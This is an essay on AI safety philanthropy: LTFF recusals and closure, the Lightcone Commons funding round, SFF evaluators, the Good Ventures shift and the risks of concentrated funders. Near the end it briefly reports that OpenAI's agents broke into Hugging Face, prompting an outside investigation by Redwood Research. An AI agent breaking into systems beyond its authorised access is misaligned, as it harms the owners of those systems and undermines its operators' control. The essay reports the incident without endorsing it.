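Managers did not have to disclose recusals publicly, but the LTFF sometimes disclosed them. In 2021 it gave $60,000 to Adam Shimi, a researcher. Evan Hubinger, a guest manager, was mentoring Shimi for about an hour a week and took no part in the vote or the final discussion. Gleave, who wrote up the decision, still counted Hubinger's mentoring as a reason to make the grant. That seems fair to Shimi, since the mentoring was real, but it shows that a recused manager's judgement could still help an application.

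Both of the worked examples in EA Funds' rules are about a manager's tie to an applicant. They offer little help when a fund's chair also works for one of its biggest donors, because that tie affects every grant and the chair cannot recuse themselves from all of them. In 2023, EA Funds ended this double role and said it was unlikely to let anyone chair a fund while working at Open Philanthropy again. The announcement did not rule out Open Philanthropy employees serving as ordinary fund managers. Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* covers its own staff's grant investigations, gifts and personal investments.

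### Passing on applications

Funders can share applicants without sharing money. In its spring 2021 report, the LTFF said it had referred two grants worth $120,000 to private donors, while making $1.65 million in grants from its own money. Such referrals helped applicants who did not want a public write-up, since private donors did not have to publish one.

Applications also reached the Long-Term Future Fund through another funder. In December 2021 the writer Scott Alexander announced the winners of ACX Grants, a small-grants programme run from his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The LTFF had volunteered to judge every application that concerned AI or the rationalist and effective altruist communities. It had not finished deciding, so Alexander announced the other winners first.

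The LTFF was also one of five partners in a later ACX Grants "impact market", according to Scene Wiki's *The Long Term Future Fund*. In such a market, investors pay for a project at the start, and a funder may later buy the credit from them if the project turns out well.

Paying jointly takes more coordination. In 2021 the LTFF awarded up to $200,000 to David Krueger, who was starting an AI safety group at the University of Cambridge. The managers expected SFF to want to support Krueger too, and thought the two funders should split the cost. They arranged that the first $120,000 of any SFF grant to Krueger would go to the LTFF instead. If SFF gave at least that much, the LTFF would end up paying $80,000. This let Krueger make offers to students without waiting for SFF, and the LTFF did not lose money by going first.

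That deal was arranged specially for one grantee. Lightcone Commons does the same thing by formula for everyone in the round, and it also pools applications. Before the first round, it imported recent applications from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, a public listing of projects that need money. The LTFF sent nearly all of its applications, leaving out those that applicants had not agreed to share. Applicants received an email explaining how to edit the imported version. People who apply to the Epistemics Fund, sponsored by the research organisation Ought, also enter the standard round automatically, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*.

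This saves applicants a lot of form-filling. It also means that one evaluator's opinion of them can influence others, because evaluators in later rounds will be able to read earlier comments on the same organisation. Under the LTFF's old referrals, an applicant one funder disliked could usually start afresh with the next.

### The first Lightcone Commons round

When Habryka opened the platform in July 2026, these funders had provisionally agreed to take part:

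| Funder | Provisional amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others gave $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5 million |
| Two anonymous donors | At least $3 million and at least $2 million |
| LTFF | About $2 million |
| ARM Fund | About $2 million |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | About $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | About $100,000 |

The total is a little over $24 million. Roughly 60% of it was to come from Tallinn and Moskovitz, the main donors behind SFF, Lightspeed and Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz planned to give $10 million over the first year if the round went well.

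Several of the evaluators also had earlier ties to these funders. Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz had both evaluated applications for SFF in 2025. Habryka and Parikh came from the LTFF. Elizabeth Van Nostrand had received $101,800 from Lightspeed in 2023 for three projects, including the study of vegan nutrition. The other two of the initial seven evaluators were Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Yafah Edelman of the research group Epoch AI.

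Habryka planned to announce the recommendations by 23 October. By mid-November Lightcone Commons had decided on the grants and posted a report on the round. Funders could change their budgets or withdraw until the round ended, so the July list shows what they intended to give, which may differ from what they gave.

The LTFF's contribution came from the roughly $3.7 million it still had when it closed. Its managers kept control of about $2.8 million, to spend on existing applications and through Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million was for the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds opened in 2026 under a new lead, Lowe Lundin, to support early-stage projects that reduce risks from powerful AI. If about $2 million went through Lightcone Commons, about $800,000 was left for the existing applications.

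The managers chose this split mainly because donors had trusted them in particular. They kept three quarters under their own direction to respect that trust, and they had enough applications to spend the money before they left without lowering their standards. With the seed grant, Lundin's fund could start making grants before it had raised any money. The LTFF's outgoing lead also planned to advise the new fund.

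Habryka helped manage the LTFF and also headed the platform that would distribute much of its money. To avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, Lightcone waived all its fees on the LTFF's contribution, which would have been about $100,000 on $2 million. A commenter on the EA Forum welcomed the waiver but thought bias in where the money went was a larger problem, which the waiver did not address. The commenter expected many recipients in such a small field to be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them, and considered this inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

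The waiver also left Lightcone with a financial interest in the LTFF taking part. Tallinn would give $10 million only if the platform found another $10 million, and the platform's 3% share of Tallinn's money would be $300,000 before any discount. On the provisional figures, the other funders had offered about $14.3 million. Without the LTFF and the ARM Fund, both of which Parikh led, the total would have been about $10.3 million, barely enough to meet Tallinn's condition.

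## Did several funders make the field more independent?

The case for having several funders rests on three claims: an applicant rejected by one funder can apply to another, a line of work can continue after one donor stops supporting it, and people who live on grants can criticise a funder without losing their income. Funders need different evaluators to provide the first benefit and different donors to provide the second.

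### A second judgement

Funders turn down good projects for reasons that have little to do with merit. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that ACX Grants received 654 applications and funded 42. Many of the rejected applications had "great ideas", but the evaluators sometimes could not study them in enough depth, had complicated conflicts of interest, or lacked the money. Another funder with different expertise and personal connections could solve the first two problems.

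In the 2023 announcement from EA Funds, Claire Zabel wrote that the LTFF and its sister fund had often supported projects that Open Philanthropy's staff thought valuable but had not come across themselves. This is some evidence that additional funders can find projects another funder misses, though Zabel was not an outsider, since she supervised both funds' chairs.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round shows how much evaluators can differ even when one donor, in this case Jaan Tallinn, supplies all the money. Twelve evaluators worked in three groups: a main track of six, and two tracks of three, one giving special attention to fairness and the other to freedom. Of the 88 awards the fund listed, 28 included no money recommended by the main track's evaluators, so those applicants benefited from having other groups consider them.

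Some of the gaps make the disagreement look larger than it was. The main track recommended $46,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the freedom track recommended $1,561,000. But MIRI's president, Nate Soares, was one of the main track's evaluators and may have had to recuse himself. Groups also have less reason to fund a project once another group has paid for most of what it needs.

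Funders rarely publish rejections, so it is hard to find a documented case of one funder rejecting a project on its merits and another then funding it. According to Bergal and colleagues, the LTFF paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023 but formally referred only two applications to other funders. Rejected applicants who wanted a second evaluation therefore usually had to approach another funder themselves.

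### When a donor leaves

In June 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, announced that it would stop supporting several areas of work. They made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking, according to Open Philanthropy's post about the change. Good Ventures hoped that other donors would take up some of the work, but it did not publish a list of what it had dropped. Much of what outsiders know comes from the people who answered a question on the EA Forum, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*

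| Who lost support | What replaced it |
|---|---|
| Wild Animal Initiative | The Navigation Fund, through 2026 |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | The Navigation Fund, through 2026 |
| Rethink Priorities, insect welfare | The Navigation Fund, through 2026 |
| Rethink Priorities, digital sentience | Some money, with no long-term commitment |
| Scientists studying insect sentience | Part of the money, with help from a new foundation |
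| Leaf, a programme for school students | Nothing by late 2024 |

The clearest cases of one funder replacing another were in animal welfare, where the new money came from one foundation, the Navigation Fund. Open Philanthropy had provided 80–90% of the Shrimp Welfare Project's money, and a pledge from the Navigation Fund extended that support by about a year. The project survived but still relied on one donor at a time.

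Lightcone Infrastructure is the best example close to AI safety. According to one commenter, Oliver Habryka said that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had stopped funding Lightcone. SFF recommended $1,311,000 for it in 2025, more than three times its 2023 recommendation. Even so, a reader of Mowshowitz's post in July 2026 thought Lightcone seemed "perennially in danger of going bankrupt".

The commenters disagreed about why Lightcone lost its support. Some thought Open Philanthropy was avoiding anyone associated with the American right. Others countered that it had earlier funded the Niskanen Center, a think tank with libertarian roots, and a project of the American Conservative Union.

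### Room to criticise

Habryka later criticised both organisations in public. In a podcast that Telleen-Lawton shared on the EA Forum (*Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, 2025), he argued that Moskovitz had become more worried about reputation around 2023 and that this had stifled Open Philanthropy. Lightcone continued to operate, and about a year later Moskovitz provisionally agreed to give about $5 million through its new platform, so the criticism had not ended relations between them.

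Habryka had less to lose than most grantees, though, because he had already lost Open Philanthropy's funding and still had Tallinn's. Someone who still gets most of their budget from Coefficient Giving would risk more by voicing criticism, and nobody can count the criticisms such people withhold.

EA Funds had this problem in mind when it separated from Open Philanthropy in 2023. It hoped that people would be more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy, that smaller projects would rely less on a single funder, and that its own managers would feel less beholden. It also wanted to be free to try things that Open Philanthropy considered less promising. It replaced the funds' chairs and ended the regular meetings between Zabel and the head of EA Funds, who would instead meet a board member from outside Open Philanthropy.

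The separation had drawbacks, most of which EA Funds foresaw: more time spent raising money, good applications turned down, and difficulty finding new chairs. That year EA Funds (2023) told donors it had an "unexpectedly large funding shortage". Asya Bergal, the departing chair, admitted in *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* that the wider community had fairly little insight into how the fund operated. That made it hard for outsiders to tell how independent its decisions were.

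After its May 2023 support, Open Philanthropy recommended two more grants to EA Funds, totaling $5,026,513. The LTFF had therefore gained more independence in its decisions than in its income. Zabel described the donation match similarly, saying that Open Philanthropy wanted the judgement of donors outside its staff to guide its funding, partly to guard against its own blind spots.

### What extra funders cost

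Funders whose staff and advisers know one another may make the same mistakes. Mowshowitz expects new donors to hand much of their money to cautious regranting organisations whose mistakes are correlated. Social pressure can have a similar effect. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (2026), Nathan Young recalls hearing that groups of friends had performed for regrantors, and that one regrantor had favoured people they found attractive. These stories are second-hand, but any funder who gives money to acquaintances would face the same temptation.

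More funders also give a harmful project more chances to find money. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the "unilateralist's curse". When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, and each may misjudge the action's value, the most optimistic person effectively decides for everyone.

Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose each of five funders would approve a good project with probability 30% and a harmful one with probability 10%. If they judge independently, the good project has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of approval from at least one funder, and the harmful project has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵).

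| Illustration | Good project gets money | Harmful project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 30% | 10% |
| Five funders with identical judgements | 30% | 10% |
| Five independent funders, any one of whom can pay | 83% | 41% |
| Five independent funders, at least two of whom must agree | 47% | 8% |

Real funders' judgments fall somewhere between identical and independent. If the five made a single shared decision half the time and decided separately the other half, a good project would have about a 57% chance of being funded and a harmful one about 25%. Critics therefore cannot make both complaints at full strength, because funders who think alike rescue few good projects but also add little risk of funding harmful ones.

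The effect of adding funders also depends on the mix of applications. With 100 good proposals and 10 harmful ones, a single funder would on average support 30 good projects and one harmful project. Five independent funders would together support about 83 good projects and four harmful ones. The 53 extra good projects outweigh the three extra harmful ones unless a harmful project does more than about 17 times as much damage as a good one does good. A wasted research stipend is nowhere near that harmful, but a project that spread dangerous technical knowledge or discredited AI safety with a government might be.

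Requiring two funders to agree would do better than a single funder on both counts in this example, but it would also reject many of the good projects that only one funder recognises as good. None of the funders compared here has such a rule. Lightcone Commons has no vetoes, so it relies on funders and evaluators to criticise each other's plans, which helps only if the most optimistic funder listens to the criticism.

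Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, told Young that the FTX Future Fund's worst errors had been "errors of omission not commission", meaning that it missed good projects. If the same is true of AI safety funders generally, the unilateralist's curse is a small drawback compared with the benefit of giving projects more chances to get funded. However, Chen runs a regranting programme and so has an obvious reason to hold that view.

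A less obvious problem is that one funder's grant can displace another's. Suppose a project needs $100,000 and funder A would have paid for all of it. If funder B gives $40,000, A pays the other $60,000 and spends the $40,000 it saved on its next choice. The project still gets $100,000, and B's money has in effect paid for something that A picked. B's grant still does some good if A chooses well, but it adds little to the range of judgements behind the field's spending.

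Displacement also drives "donor-chicken". Lightcone Commons points out on its website that a donor would rather give last and keep more money for causes that nobody else supports. The platform's formula for splitting costs removes most of the advantage of waiting, but displacement remains, because when two funders want the same project, each one's money still reduces what the other has to pay.

Applying to several funders takes a lot of applicants' time. According to Lightcone Commons, an average charitable application takes more than six months, and many applicants have to approach dozens of funders and reframe their project for each. Lightcone Commons is promoting its own solution to this problem, but SFF's recent five-month wait makes the complaint believable. Sharing applications saves most of that work without requiring funders to share opinions. Evaluators on Lightcone Commons can limit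 who sees their assessments, although the platform encourages them to be open. They could stay more independent by writing down their own view before reading anyone else's.

### The LTFF's closure as a test

If a field benefits from having several funders, closing one should leave a gap. Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF at the end, thought the gap would be tolerable. He gave his reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, though the other managers did not necessarily share all of them. Other funders had arrived since 2017, and he thought the managers had better uses for their time, such as Habryka's work on Lightcone Commons. He also doubted that a lack of time to read applications was the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well, and thought the field more urgently needed people who could notice neglected ideas and act on them.

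Parikh's last reason bears most directly on independence. Grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to policy created legal and reputational risks for CEA, the fund's host, and took up a disproportionate amount of time. Parikh had begun to choose grants with CEA's limits in mind. The LTFF had its own donors and managers but was not entirely free to follow their judgement, because every payment went through CEA's legal structure. Parikh considered CEA's caution reasonable but no longer wanted to work within it.

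EA Funds reached a different conclusion about the need for a fund like the LTFF, arguing when it launched the Transformative AI Fund that early-stage work "needs many more funders, evaluators, and organizations". It wrote that the field had plenty of courses and fellowships for finding people, but much less to help them start organisations. Months of uncertain fundraising put off potential founders, and a large donor cannot later support an organisation that never started because it lacked a first small grant.

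The new fund expects most grants to be below $150,000 and few to be above $300,000, and it plans none above about $1 million. Its seed money of about $1 million would cover six or seven grants of $150,000, or about 30 at the LTFF's median size, so it will need other donors soon.

Parikh and EA Funds can both be right about the other funders, since many of the newer programmes serve different applicants. The Astralis Foundation is offering about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, and expects most grants to be between $100,000 and $2 million (*Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, 2026). The AI company Thinking Machines offers safety researchers up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026), but credits cannot cover living costs. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is closer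 to what EA Funds offers, since it invites founders to start ambitious AI safety projects. EA Funds wants to keep funding open to ideas that no funder has thought to request.

The Transformative AI Fund also differs from the LTFF in its staffing. Lowe Lundin runs it full-time, and EA Funds is hiring a full-time programme officer who will spend more than 80% of their time on grantmaking. EA Funds credits the recent success of its Animal Welfare Fund mainly to a similar change. But Parikh thinks full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work they fund. The field may learn from having both kinds of fund, provided someone compares their results.

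It is too early to judge the fund by its reports, as EA Funds asked people to do. EA Funds promised the first quarterly report by the end of 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December. The launch announcement also declined to promise a response time.

So far, the closure has changed which funds applicants can approach more than it has changed the people involved. Parikh advises the Transformative AI Fund, runs the ARM Fund and is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, all of which are options for people who would once have applied to the LTFF. Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis, brings a new perspective, so the closure may have added some variety.

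### Where the next money comes from

SFF introduced matching pledges in 2025, partly to reduce recipients' dependence on Tallinn. Tallinn promises to add to outside donations at a set rate, up to a limit. He pledged MIRI up to $1,392,000. To receive all of it, MIRI would have to raise $464,000 if Tallinn paid $3 for every outside dollar, $1,392,000 if he paid $1, or $2,784,000 if he paid 50 cents. SFF's algorithm gave a boost to applicants who accepted matching, because their awards would also bring in outside money.

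Pledges give recipients a reason to find new supporters, and a group that finds them will be safer if Tallinn stops giving. But SFF's evaluators choose who receives a pledge, so the outside money goes to groups they picked. Some of it would probably have gone to other AI safety groups otherwise. The pledges also covered only about 28% of what SFF recommended that year, and most recipients could take the rest without persuading anyone else to give.

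People who have grown rich from AI companies may be a much larger source of funding. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic has since done so. EA Funds cites the writer Nan Ransohoff's wider estimate of $37–100 billion a year. Only part of this would go to AI safety, but 1% of the lowest figure is $370 million, more than ten times what the LTFF gave in total.

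Thousands of new donors may not bring thousands of new opinions, because many will be too busy to form their own and will ask an adviser. Open Philanthropy began advising other donors on a large scale in 2024, according to its *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*, and Parikh says that the LTFF's managers regularly advised new funds. The field could therefore gain many donors while a few dozen people continued to make most of the decisions.

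The new donors' wealth also depends on the companies that AI safety groups are supposed to scrutinise. Stan gives the example of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Redwood has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan worries that this kind of outside scrutiny will come to depend on how highly investors value AI companies.

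The older donors may have the same problem. In the post *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, written in October and published on 26 November, Chen (2026) suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were both heavily exposed to AI. Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. A commenter on a draft said that Claude had put the chance at 10%, but that their own guess would have been higher.

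If five donors had unrelated fortunes and each had a 10% chance of ruin, all five would be ruined together about once in 100,000 cases. If all five fortunes depended on AI companies, it would happen once in ten. These figures are again only an illustration, since a donor who loses 80% of a fortune can still give, but they show why the number of donors is a poor measure of how secure the money is. The FTX Future Fund had many regrantors, but it shut down when one company failed.

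Another of Chen's commenters suggested that this might not matter, because money for AI safety would be worth much less in a world where AI had stalled. That is a good reply if the crash happens because the technology has disappointed everyone, but a crash could have other causes. In reply to a separate comment about whether a crash would mean slower AI progress, Chen mentioned that a government might shut down Anthropic in favour of a rival. In that case AI safety work could be as urgent as before, but many of the people who fund it would be much poorer.
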